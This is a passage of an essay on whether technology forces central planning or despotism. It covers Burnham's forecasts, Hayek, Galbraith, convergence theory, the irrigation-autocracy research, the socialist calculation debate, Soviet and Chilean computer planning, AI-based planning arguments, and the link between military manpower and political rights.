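| 1940 | Germany would win the war, and would not attack the Soviet Union before defeating Britain | Germany had conquered most of western Europe | Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941 and surrendered in May 1945 |
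| Late 1941 | The Soviet Union was breaking in two, and its western half would join a German-led Europe | German troops were on the outskirts of Moscow | Soviet troops took Berlin |
| Early 1944 | The Soviet Union would help Japan to avoid total defeat | The two countries had just signed a new treaty | The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in August 1945 |
| Winter of 1944–45 | The Soviet Union was within sight of conquering all of Eurasia | Soviet armies were advancing quickly through eastern Europe | The Soviet advance in Europe ended in Germany and Austria |

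All four forecasts failed, and the second and fourth contradict each other. Orwell noticed that each time Burnham was "predicting a continuation of the thing that is happening". He attributed this to a worship of power, which makes whoever is winning look invincible and leads people to expect faster and more complete change than occurs.

The dates are good evidence that Burnham was extending current events. Orwell's diagnosis of power worship is more speculative, since people also extrapolate when they have no feelings about the winner, as Orwell himself did. In the same essay he called capitalism "now obviously doomed", a common opinion in Britain in 1946. He also thought that if Soviet policy continued, it could only lead to atomic war. His forecast that the Soviet regime would either democratise or perish was better, although he gave no date and the regime lasted another forty-five years.

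Orwell rightly accepted that these mistakes did not disprove the theory, since a society run by managers could lose a war. But Burnham had used Germany's victories as evidence that such societies were more efficient, and after 1945 he could no longer do so. Orwell also blamed Germany's defeat largely on dictatorship, arguing that a government that had to listen to the public would have been less likely to attack the Soviet Union while Britain was undefeated. This is plausible, but the Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army, was also a dictatorship.

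Burnham also dated his central forecast, expecting the transition to take about fifty years from the First World War, perhaps less. In the mid-1960s, salaried managers did run most large Western companies, as he had predicted. But private shareholders still owned those companies in the United States, West Germany and Japan, which all held free elections. In the Soviet Union, party officials gave orders to the factory managers. By then Burnham had turned to other forecasts, beginning with a 1947 book about a struggle for world empire.

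The war provided a better test of whether large industry needs central command. Burnham had written that the democracies could defeat Germany only by becoming more managerial than Germany, and they did move far in that direction. The American government stopped civilian car production in February 1942 and told manufacturers what to build instead. Britain allocated labour and materials, and rationed food and clothing. Both governments gave up most of these powers after the war. The United States closed its War Production Board within three months of Japan's surrender, while Britain did not end rationing until 1954. The same factories worked under central direction and then without it, so the machinery cannot have required it. An overriding goal, such as winning a war, makes central direction much easier to justify.

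### Whether machinery leads to monopoly

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist working in London, replied to these arguments in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). One chapter deals with the claim that planning is inevitable. In the version he attacked, modern technology favours ever larger firms until each industry has only one or a few, and people must then choose between control by private monopolies and by the government.

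Hayek denied that large firms had come to dominate industry because they were more efficient. He cited an American government inquiry of 1941, which had found that monopolies often came from agreements between firms and were encouraged by public policy. He also argued that if technology caused monopoly, it should have appeared first in Britain, the most advanced industrial country. It appeared instead in Germany and the United States, which were newer to industry and protected their manufacturers with tariffs, and it spread in Britain only after the country adopted a general tariff in the early 1930s. German governments had deliberately promoted cartels, which are agreements between firms to fix prices or share out sales.

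Germany and the United States industrialised later than Britain, but by 1900 they led it in steel, chemicals and electrical equipment, the industries where large plants saved the most money. Their big firms may therefore have come from newer technology as well as from tariffs, which weakens the argument from timing.

Hayek's claim about policy has better support. German courts enforced cartel agreements, while American law banned them from 1890 and many American firms merged instead, so similar machinery went with different kinds of business organisation. The best example came later than Hayek's writing. After the war, the Allies broke up IG Farben, a giant formed in 1925 when Germany's main chemical companies merged. Three of its successors, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, became some of the largest chemical companies in the world, which suggests that making chemicals had never required a monopoly.

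Some industries do tend toward monopoly for technical reasons. A second set of water pipes or power lines in the same street wastes money, and Hayek accepted that some monopolies were unavoidable. But countries have handled these industries in several ways, including city ownership, national ownership and regulated private ownership, and have left most other industries to competition.

Hayek predicted that a country that kept moving towards comprehensive planning would end in dictatorship. After 1945 Britain nationalised coal, railways, gas, electricity and steel, but it continued to hold free elections and later sold most of these industries. Hayek's defenders correctly reply that Britain never planned its whole economy, but its experience shows that a country can put large industries under central ownership and remain a democracy.

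In *The New Industrial State* (1967), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that modern technology forces large companies to plan. He compared Ford's first car with the Mustang. The first car reached customers in 1903, a few months after the company was founded. The Mustang, launched in 1964, took more than three years to prepare, and the tools to build it cost $50 million. Galbraith argued that a company that spends so much before it sells anything cannot leave its prices, supplies and customers to chance, so committees of specialists, which he called the "technostructure", have to plan them.

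In Galbraith's account, corporations did the planning, so there were several hundred plans instead of one. The state supported these plans by keeping total demand steady, educating the workforce, paying for risky research and restraining wages and prices. This makes step 5 much weaker, and Galbraith did not think the machinery required a dictatorship.

Galbraith was right that costly technology makes firms plan. A modern chip factory can cost more than $10 billion and takes years to build. But he overestimated how far planning could protect a firm from the market. The Penn Central railway, one of the largest American companies, went bankrupt in 1970. Japanese carmakers took a large part of the American market from Ford and the other Detroit companies. The United States tried general wage and price controls in 1971, abandoned them in 1974 and has not reimposed them since. The federal government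 rescued Chrysler in 1980 and General Motors in 2009, which supports Galbraith's view that the state backs the largest firms, although General Motors still went through bankruptcy.

### Whether industry made the two sides of the Cold War alike

Around 1960 several social scientists proposed what became known as convergence theory. They reasoned that if technology shapes society, capitalist and communist countries with the same technology should become more alike. In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), Clark Kerr and three other American economists described a "logic of industrialism" by which every industrial country needed educated workers, professional managers and a large web of rules. They expected this to produce a society in which the state, enterprises and occupational associations shared power. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in 1961 that each side was learning from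 the other, with Western governments doing more planning and communist governments experimenting with prices and with rewards for managers.

These writers considered the same kind of industry as Lenin and Burnham but expected a mixed economy, with power more dispersed than in the Soviet Union. They were roughly right about the West for a time. Government spending in the rich democracies rose from a little over a quarter of national income in 1960 to more than two fifths in 1980. Communist governments did not make a comparable shift toward markets. The Soviet Union began giving factories more freedom in 1965 but had largely abandoned the reform by the early 1970s. In 1989 the communist governments of eastern Europe began to fall, and most of their successors adopted market economies and held competitive elections.

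China fits the theory less well. Since 1978 it has become the world's largest manufacturer and moved a long way towards a market economy, but the Communist Party has kept its monopoly on power. Industrial countries became more alike in schooling, city life and the kinds of jobs people do, but they did not all adopt the same political order.

The division of Germany comes closest to an experiment. The two states founded in 1949 had the same language and technical education, and had shared a government until 1945. East Germany had central planning and a single ruling party, while West Germany had markets and elections. Both systems lasted forty years, so large industry did not require either of them. By the end, output per worker in the East was well under half the Western level. Planning was not the only cause of the gap, since the Soviet Union had imposed the Eastern system and taken away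 a good deal of machinery after the war. The comparison still counts against the claim that modern industry works best under central command.

### Irrigation and despotism

Statistical tests of these arguments are rare, because industrial countries are few and influence one another. The best one concerns irrigation, a much older technology. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the German-American historian Karl August Wittfogel argued that large-scale irrigation had produced despotic states in Egypt, Mesopotamia, India, China, the Andes and Mexico. According to *Irrigation and Autocracy* (Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, 2012), he reasoned that somebody had to assemble the labour to build dams and canals, and that the rulers who did so then controlled the water everyone needed. Wittfogel made an exception of Japan, where the land allowed only small local schemes.

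Historians and anthropologists mostly rejected the theory. Archaeologists found that states had existed for centuries, sometimes millennia, before large irrigation works. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described farmers who ran their own canals, including those around Valencia in Spain, who have elected officials for centuries to divide the water and settle disputes. Bentzen and colleagues reply that such arrangements tend to be less stable and shorter-lived than centralised ones, though Valencia's is an exception.

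In *Irrigation and Autocracy*, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) asked whether countries whose farming historically depended on irrigation are less democratic today. Simply comparing irrigated countries with the rest could mislead, because autocracy may have led to irrigation if autocrats are better at building canals, and wealth can lead to more of both irrigation and democracy. The researchers therefore used soil and climate to estimate where irrigation would have been most valuable, whether or not anybody built it.

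An earlier version, also called *Irrigation and autocracy*, sets out the method in detail. It uses estimates by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization for squares of land about nine kilometres across. A country's irrigation potential is the share of its arable land on which irrigation would more than double the harvest. Egypt scores 1, Argentina 0.42 and the United Kingdom 0. The measure of democracy is polity2, an index that runs from −10 for the most autocratic countries to +10 for the most democratic, averaged over 1991 to 2010. For 160 countries, the study then estimates the equation

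democracy = *a* + *b* × (irrigation potential) + (other factors)

*b* is the difference in democracy score between a country with full irrigation potential and a country with none. It is −9.7 in a simple comparison and −5.8 after allowing for differences between continents. The published article puts the gap at about six points. Algeria has an irrigation potential of 0.79, so the estimate implies that its history of irrigation lowered its score by 0.79 × 6, or nearly five points, and that without that history it would have scored about 7 in 2010, the same as Turkey, instead of 2.

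The effect is large but not very precise. In the earlier version, it falls to 3.7 points and is only weakly significant when the equation includes the Muslim share of the population. The smaller figure may not be better, because dry countries are often Muslim and controlling for religion may remove some of the effect of irrigation. The gap is about eleven points among countries that Europeans never colonised, but only three and a half among former colonies. Irrigation potential also predicts recorded irrigation rather poorly, so the effect of an extra thousand hectares of canals is uncertain. The result survives controls for rainfall, temperature, oil and income, but a dry climate could still affect politics in ways unrelated to canals.

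Bentzen and colleagues also explain the link differently from Wittfogel. They think irrigation let landowners in dry regions monopolise the water and the good land, and that these landowners later had the power and the motive to resist democracy. Irrigation also made harvests predictable, so a landlord or tax collector knew how much to demand. Egyptian officials could set taxes in advance from the height of the Nile flood. In their 2017 article, Bentzen and colleagues find that countries dependent on irrigation have more unequal landholding, which supports this account. Their study therefore supports Wittfogel's link between irrigation and despotism, but not his claim that the need for coordination caused it. If the cause was a monopoly of water, wider ownership might have prevented despotism, however much coordination the canals needed.

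Modern irrigation fits the monopoly explanation too. The earlier version finds no clear relation within continents between democracy and the area countries had equipped for irrigation in 2000. It attributes this to drills and pumps, which now let independent farmers reach groundwater cheaply, without a canal that a landlord can close.

Powerful landowners have not always opposed democracy. *Landowners and Democracy* notes that Britain became democratic with the eventual support of its landed class, and that landed elites in Colombia, Pakistan, Thailand and Venezuela have more recently backed moves towards democracy. Wittfogel listed India as a despotism, but it has had elected governments for nearly all the time since independence. Irrigation does not require autocracy, though a history of it seems to have made autocracy more likely. Bentzen and colleagues think the effect works through institutions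 that formed long before modern democracy, and they doubt that Sweden would become an autocracy if its climate became like Egypt's.

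## Computers and AI as arguments for central planning

Later supporters of planning accepted that it would take much more mathematics than Lenin had expected, and argued that computers could do the calculations. Some writers now make a similar argument about AI.

### What a planner has to calculate

Suppose an economy produces only coal and steel. Each tonne of steel takes one tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, for rails and machinery. Households want 80 tonnes of coal and 10 tonnes of steel. The planner can't simply order those amounts, because the mines and mills would use up part of them. If *c* and *s* are the total outputs of coal and steel, the plan has to satisfy two equations:

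*c* = *s* + 80

*s* = 0.1*c* + 10

The solution is 100 tonnes of coal and 20 of steel. The mills burn 20 tonnes of the coal and the mines use 10 tonnes of the steel, which leaves the 80 tonnes of coal and 10 of steel that households wanted.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) gives the general form, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed: *x* = *Ax* + *d*. *x* lists the total output of every good, *d* lists what final users want, and *A* records how much of each good goes into making each of the others. Computers solve such equations easily. In one of the paper's tests, a computer solved a version with 2,600 goods in less than a hundredth of a second.

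But the example assumes that the planner knows the true recipes, that there is only one way to make each good, and that somebody has already settled on 80 and 10. Most of the dispute over planning is about those assumptions.

### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the dispute in 1920. One of his examples was a government deciding whether to build a railway. The line would save labour and fuel but use steel and land that had other uses. The government could compare the savings with the resources used only in a common unit, which market prices provide. But if the state owns every mine, mill and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. According to Dahdah's *History and Analysis of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (1987), Mises concluded that planners would have no rational basis for allocating such goods.

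Other economists had already shown that the equations describing a market in balance could also describe a socialist economy. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve so many equations in practice. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could avoid solving them by announcing a price for each machine and material and letting the managers of state firms decide how much to buy and produce at those prices. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over, until supply and demand matched. Hayek objected in 1940 that this might work for standard goods such as steel, but a board could hardly set prices for the many machines a factory orders only once.

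In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek made a deeper objection, now known as the knowledge problem. The facts a planner would put into the equations are scattered among millions of people, and often exist only in their local choices. A shipping agent knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and that knowledge is worthless a week later. Prices let people act on such facts without anyone having to collect them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise without knowing why. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) separates this argument from another of Hayek's, that no single mind could process all the information even if it were collected. A faster computer helps only with processing the information, not with collecting it.

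Meanwhile a Leningrad mathematician, Leonid Kantorovich, had found a way to choose between different uses of the same resources. He published it in 1939, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide its timber among its machines. Economists now call the method linear programming. Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of machine time and 70 planks. A chair takes one hour and one plank and is worth 3 roubles. A table takes two hours and one plank and is worth 5. Making only chairs would yield 210 roubles before the planks ran out, and making only tables would yield 250 before the machine time ran out. The best plan is 40 chairs and 30 tables, worth 270.

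The same calculation gives each resource a value, which economists call its shadow price. One more hour of machine time would add 2 roubles to the total, and one more plank would add 1. At those prices a chair costs 3 roubles to make and a table costs 5, so both break even. A stool that took an hour and a plank but was worth only 2 roubles would lose money, so the best plan leaves it out. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) reviews the general theorem that a plan passes the test for being optimal if and only if there are shadow prices at which every activity in use breaks even and no unused activity would make a profit.

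McAllester finds it ironic that a Soviet economist showed how closely an optimal plan resembles a market of competing, profit-seeking producers. The theorem is a partial answer to Mises, because it shows that planners can calculate prices for machines and materials that nobody trades. But someone still has to set the values of consumer goods, such as 3 roubles for a chair and 5 for a table. McAllester bases those values on what consumers will pay, so his automated economy still includes a market for consumer goods.

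In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange wrote that his reply to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in under a second. To him, the market looked like a "computing device of the preelectronic age". But he conceded that some problems would be too large for any computer, and he expected shops to go on selling consumer goods at market prices. He thought computers would be most useful for long-term investment, because today's prices are a poor guide to conditions that the investment itself will change. He was replying to the older claim that nobody could solve the equations, and did not discuss Hayek's 1945 argument that planners could not gather the data for them.

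### What the Soviet Union and Chile tried

Soviet planners worked mostly by hand. For each important material, the State Planning Committee, Gosplan, drew up a balance sheet of expected supplies and requirements. If steel was short, planners could order more, but making it took more coal, so the coal sheet no longer balanced. In the two-good economy above, a planner might start by ordering 80 tonnes of coal and 10 of steel. Correcting both sheets gives 90 and 18, then 98 and 19, then 99 and 19.8, so three rounds bring the plan within 1 percent of the answer. Gosplan kept around two thousand of these balances and had time for very few rounds. It often closed the remaining gaps by telling factories to use less material or by cutting supplies to consumer industries. The data were also poor. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, an essay on Soviet mathematical planning, repeats one researcher's complaint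 that cleaning data took 90 percent of his time.

The Soviet Union industrialised and fought the Second World War with this method, so a country could run large industries without market prices for machines. It also had chronic shortages and much waste. Mises's defenders can fairly reply that he had denied that planners could calculate rationally, not that they could keep factories running, and that Soviet planners could look up foreign prices.

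In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began promoting a national computer network to replace the paperwork of Soviet planning. The network, later known by its Russian initials as OGAS, would link a centre in Moscow to as many as 200 centres in large cities, which would in turn connect to perhaps 20,000 centres in factories and offices. He estimated that it would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years. In October 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, declined to fund the full network and let ministries build separate computer systems instead, many of which could not exchange data.

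The media scholar Benjamin Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that rivalry within the government did most to defeat OGAS, though its cost and the state of Soviet computing would have made it difficult in any case. The finance ministry and the central statistical office each had reasons to resist a network that somebody else might control. Ministries guarded their own information, and factory managers were reluctant to let Moscow see their real stocks. Economists who wanted to reform prices and incentives also competed with Glushkov for the leadership's support. OGAS therefore did not test whether computers could have planned the economy, but its failure suggests that a dictatorship may be unable to centralise information even when some of its leaders want to.

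In 1971 Chile's socialist government, led by Salvador Allende, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help it run the firms it was nationalising. His system, Cybersyn, used telex machines to send production figures from factories to a computer in Santiago, where software looked for unusual changes. A factory had a set time to solve a problem before the system alerted the officials above it. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find working trucks and direct supplies. When a military coup overthrew Allende in September 1973, only part of the nationalised industry was connected and the system's operations room was still a prototype.

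Free-market writers often treat Cybersyn as a trial of computerised central planning. Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* connects it to Lange's essay, and Martinez, in *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?*, describes Cybersyn as an attempt to coordinate the entire national economy. Fernández Salguero draws on the historian Eden Medina to describe it as a feedback system that left decisions to people and passed only selected problems upwards. This description is closer to Beer's design, which did not calculate an optimal plan. The strike showed that fast messages were valuable in an emergency, but the coup came before anyone could learn much more.

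### How long would an optimal plan take to compute?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long Kantorovich's method would take to plan a whole economy, assuming that the planners had perfect data and an agreed goal. His estimate appears in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planners.

For the best general methods then known, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough grew roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to choose. A problem 1,000 times as large therefore takes about 30 billion (1,000^3.5) times as long. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. He chose 12 million because the economist Alec Nove had reported that the Soviet Union made about that many distinct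 products in 1983. The plan also has to say where each product goes, since a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With 1,000 locations there are 12 billion variables, and one plan takes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

Faster machines change the answer a great deal. The table assumes that computing speed doubles every eighteen months.

| Speed compared with Shalizi's assumption | Years of doubling needed | Time to compute one plan |
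|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 times as fast | 15 | 1 year |
| 1 million times as fast | 30 | 9 hours |
| 30 billion times as fast | 52 | 1 second |

The result also depends heavily on the number of locations. With 100 instead of 1,000, the original machine would need about four months. With a million, finishing in a second would require a computer about 10²¹ times as fast, and Shalizi estimated that reaching that speed would take just over a century of doubling.

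Better methods have since helped too. In *PDLP*, Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025) solved a problem with 1.18 billion variables to within 1 percent of the best answer, in 21 hours on a single machine. The problem concerned the shortest route through 100 million stars. By Shalizi's formula, a problem of that size would have taken nearly four months. In *D-PDLP*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used eight graphics processors to solve problems about routing many goods through a network. These had about 126 million variables and took between 8 and 29 minutes.

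Shalizi's problem has 12 billion variables, ten times as many as the star problem. The method of Applegate and colleagues would need about nine days to solve it if the time grew in proportion to size, and about eight years if it grew as *n*^3.5. An economic planning problem might also be harder than a map of stars. After six days, the same program had not solved a production and inventory problem with only 18 million variables, which an older method solved in under six hours. So a thousand years is no longer a good estimate, but nobody has shown that the full problem can be solved in practice.

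Some supporters of central planning think that planning was never hard. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott has argued that a computer can quickly work out the inputs for a whole economy. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, agreed that it can, but replied that this calculation only adds up the materials for a plan somebody has already chosen, as in the coal and steel example. Finding the best plan means comparing different products and ways of making them. Announcing prices, as Lange had proposed, doesn't make this easier, because computing the right prices is as hard as computing the plan.

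Kantorovich's method also assumes that doubling output takes exactly double the inputs. Many activities have fixed costs, such as the fuel and crew for a flight, whether it carries two passengers or two hundred. No general method efficiently solves large planning problems with fixed costs. Shalizi pointed out that fixed costs also undermine the theorems about market efficiency, because fixed costs encourage monopoly.

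### What faster computers cannot supply

People lie to planners. A factory manager can exaggerate the factory's needs to get spare materials, or hide its capacity to get an easier target. In the coal and steel example, suppose the mines report needing 0.2 tonnes of steel for each tonne of coal instead of the true 0.1. Solving the equations with the false figure gives 112.5 tonnes of coal and 32.5 of steel. The country then makes over 60 percent more steel than it needs, and the mines can hoard more than 11 tonnes of it. Audits and penalties can reduce such lying, but planners cannot tell from the equations alone that 0.2 is false, however much computing power they have.

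The planners also need to know how much people value each good relative to every other. Kantorovich sometimes avoided this question by fixing the proportions in advance, for example three nappies for every towel, and then maximizing the number of sets produced, but somebody still had to choose the proportions. A dictator would have no better idea of what people value. Citizens could vote on broad summaries, but officials would then settle millions of details that also depend on people's values.

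Even people who agreed on a plan might dislike the results, so planners need continual feedback. Shops provide it when goods sell out or stay on the shelf. Shalizi did not think markets should decide everything, since they give more weight to the wishes of the rich than to the needs of the poor. He thought planning works well in limited areas with good data and a clear goal, and that those areas would grow as computers improved. Large companies already plan internally, but their goal is profit and they can look up the prices of most of what they buy.

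### The argument from AI

Robson and Tosi's *AI and Political Economy* quotes the legal scholar Feng Xiang's claim that AI offers "for the first time, a real alternative" to market signals. In Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) called this hope "AI socialism" and said he thought it answered Hayek only superficially, because Hayek was concerned with how people adapt to change and create new information as well as with how to process existing facts. Acemoglu also thought that concentrated power would be dangerous even if the calculations were perfect. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and he used it to extract grain while millions starved.

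Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take the challenge to Hayek more seriously. They argue that AI can turn know-how that once existed only in a worker's head into data that a head office can copy, and that it can process far more data than any manager. They model a head office with *N* local managers. Centralised ownership is certain to be more efficient if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here λ is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when the head office coordinates everything, *K* is the number of branches whose information the head office can process, and α is the share of a manager's contribution that the manager could achieve alone. In a chain of 100 cafés where α is 0.2, if the head office can keep track of 50 cafés, coordination has to make effort about 2.4 times as productive to guarantee that centralisation is worthwhile. If AI lets the head office keep track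 of all 100, the threshold falls to 1.2.

Their evidence comes from companies. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Much of this happened before modern AI, and it shows that information technology can help large firms grow. But Walmart still has competitors, and customers can refuse to buy what it has planned. Its sales records are useful evidence of what people want because customers chose how to spend their own money. A planner who abolished the market would lose much of that information. Martinez similarly argues that algorithms still depend on meaningful economic information.

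Supporters can reply that an AI system could learn from surveys, sensors and conversations instead. It might learn a good deal that way, including what poor people need but cannot afford. But survey respondents give up nothing to get what they ask for, and they may exaggerate if their answers affect how much they receive. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* criticizes optimists for often treating such unsolved problems as engineering details.

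A June 2026 study by Fernández Salguero examined a computer simulation of an economy with 150 industries, in which a planner and two kinds of market each tried to meet demand. The planner's average loss, a combined score for shortages, inequality, corruption and other failings, was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of the two markets. The planner did better in every simulated world. But in a typical world, 61 of the 150 industries had no firms, and none could enter. The planner also knew how every industry depended on the others, and the program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Fernández Salguero concludes that the results do not show planning to be superior. A fair test would at least have to let firms enter industries with unmet demand.

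### Whether AI makes planning necessary

Even if AI solved all these problems, it would only make central planning possible. To prove that AI requires planning, someone would have to show that markets cannot work once AI is widespread. Feng Xiang came closer to this in the same 2018 article, arguing that AI left to market forces would concentrate wealth among a few owners. If machines replaced most workers, many people might have no wages to spend. That is a serious argument for sharing the income from AI, but a government could do that by taxing the owners and giving everyone money to spend in markets. McAllester suggests that market prices would reflect human values better if all consumers had the same basic income. To justify public control, Feng has to rule out that arrangement as well as the present distribution of wealth.

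AI also strengthens the planner's competitors. In *Markets, Bureaucracy, Democracy, ... AI?* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell notes that AI helps companies such as Amazon, eBay and Temu run vast markets with little human oversight. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) considers markets in which AI agents negotiate for their users. Such agents could also give ordinary buyers some of the help that only large firms could once afford.

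Experiments with such agents have had mixed results. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated classic trading experiments with AI agents in place of people. Prices moved more slowly than in human markets toward the level that balances supply and demand, or never reached it, and the agents allocated goods less efficiently. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a more successful market, in which agents running on a cheap model competed for parts of a news research task. Together they achieved 82 percent of the accuracy gain that a stronger model offered, at about a tenth of its cost, counting the cost of assessing their work. Neither experiment involved a national economy, but the auction shows that dividing work among competing agents can be useful even when all of them are machines.

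Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect AI to centralise many decisions, mainly within firms. They accept that AI can also decentralise decisions by giving branches the head office's expertise, and that local control remains valuable where conditions change quickly. They also point out that machines create new situations that other machines must deal with. A planner in 2026 has far better computers than Gosplan had, but the firms and households whose behaviour the planner would have to predict have better computers too.

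## Whether rulers need the people as soldiers and workers

Some have argued that ordinary people gain bargaining power, and with it rights, when rulers need them to fight or work, and lose that power when machines can replace them. George Orwell applied a version of this argument to weapons in 1945, and several writers now apply it to AI.

### When rulers give way

An inequality expresses the argument. Rulers grant rights if

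*C* < *W* + *R* + *pL*

*C* is what the rulers lose by granting the rights, mostly through higher taxes. The right-hand side is what they expect to lose by refusing. *W* is the loss if people withhold their work, taxes or military service, and *R* is the cost of repression. A revolution may succeed anyway, with probability *p*, and the rulers would then lose *L*.

Suppose that *C* is 30, *W* is 20, *R* is 10, *p* is 10 percent and *L* is 100. Refusing costs 40, which is more than *C*, so the rulers give way. If machines then take over most of the work and the policing, *W* and *R* might each fall to 5 and *p* to 2 percent. Refusing then costs 12, which is less than *C*, so the rulers refuse, even if people want the rights just as much.

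Rulers can need people badly and still give them nothing. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers and used force to keep them working. After the Black Death made labour scarce, peasants in much of western Europe won more freedom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually tied peasants to the land. *W* is large only if people can stop working, so the argument depends on how easily rulers can force people to work, as well as on how much they need the labour.

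Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *Democratization or Repression?*, explain why rulers might grant the vote instead of handing out money. A ruler can cancel a handout once unrest has passed, so people have little reason to believe a promise of money. Extending the vote makes a promise of redistribution credible because it changes who will set taxes in future.

They also ask why rulers don't make only a small concession, such as giving the vote to the middle class alone. In their model, the poor do not know how strong the government is and may take a small concession as a sign of weakness. Suppose the concession is worth 3 to the poor, but it leads them to think the government is equally likely to win or lose a fight. They would gain 10 from a successful revolution and lose 2 from a failed one, so revolting is worth 4 on average, and they revolt. A government that foresees this will choose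 between repression and full democracy. A government that can repress people without losing anything concedes nothing, and automated soldiers and police might put many governments in that position.

There is some historical evidence that rulers democratised because they feared revolt. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues find that credible threats led to pre-emptive reforms in nineteenth-century Europe, in Africa, and in Britain with the Great Reform Act of 1832. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on automation and democracy, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratisation, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But private gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, since strikers and mutinous soldiers don't need guns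 of their own. Von Knebel gives more weight to growing equality and to rulers' need for soldiers and educated workers.

### From muskets to mass armies

In his October 1945 article *You and the Atom Bomb*, Orwell argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend to be ages of despotism, but when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He thought the musket, which almost any country could produce, made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Ethiopians and Moroccans could fight for their independence. Tanks, battleships and bombers favoured large industrial states.

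Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have plunged the world into barbarism, or might have ended the centralised police state. Because the bomb was enormously expensive, he expected two or three super-states to divide the world, each ruled by a self-elected oligarchy, and thought the outlook for "subject peoples and oppressed classes" was even more hopeless than before. He allowed for exceptions to his rule that expensive weapons favour despotism, so he was claiming a tendency.

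The sociologist Stanislav Andreski developed a related idea in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of a population that serves in the armed forces. Every peasant who can afford a spear is useful in a fight, but if an armoured horseman costs as much as twenty peasants can spare, a hundred peasants can support only five horsemen, who can then rule the rest. *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) reports that Andreski's historical survey found that more expensive weapons and training tended to lower the ratio and increase the warriors' economic advantage. The paper's own model of premodern societies gives the same result.

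A high ratio of soldiers to population does not guarantee political rights. The Soviet Union mobilised about 30 million people in the Second World War and remained a dictatorship. More than a million Black Americans served in the same war, but most of those in the Deep South could not vote until 1965. The sociologist Yagil Levy argues that a group's ability to convert military service into rights depends partly on how militarised its society is. Andreski himself thought that large armies encouraged hierarchy. History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) recounts his prediction that a single power could keep down the population of the world fairly easily, and that even the United States would probably abandon its liberal traditions if it became that power. The prediction is untested because no state has gained control of the whole world.

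Railways had a large effect on how many soldiers a state could use. Before them, an army had to carry its food in wagons or take it from the land it marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They tested for lasting changes at three dates:

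- 1789, when the French Revolution began and, on a common view, created the nation in arms;
- 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war;
- 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical.

Armies did not grow significantly after 1789. They grew substantially after 1859, both in numbers and as a share of the population, and shrank after 1970. Countries with more kilometres of railway mobilised more of their people, and those with cruise missiles mobilised fewer.

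Causation could run the other way if countries that wanted large armies built more railways. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments expecting war often took control of railways and influenced their routes but, with a few exceptions, did not build more of them. The missile result is weaker because they have no similar defence for it. They also find that railways had more effect where literacy, their rough measure of nationalism, was higher. Patriotism may have made people willing to fight in the large armies that trains made it possible to feed.

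The railway fits Orwell's argument poorly. It was among the most expensive technologies of its time, yet rulers needed more soldiers because of it. The number of people needed to use a weapon matters separately from its price.

Evidence that rulers needed soldiers does not prove that this need led them to extend the vote. Von Knebel cites research showing that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and set a lower voting age for those who had served in the war. But war was one of several routes to the vote. New Zealand had no mass army when it became the first country with universal voting rights in 1893, and it did so by enfranchising women, who were not soldiers.

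### Democracy after 1945

Weapons became much more expensive after Orwell wrote. An American P-51 fighter cost about $51,000 in 1945, or under $1 million at today's prices, while an F-35A costs more than $80 million. By Orwell's rule, democracy should have declined.

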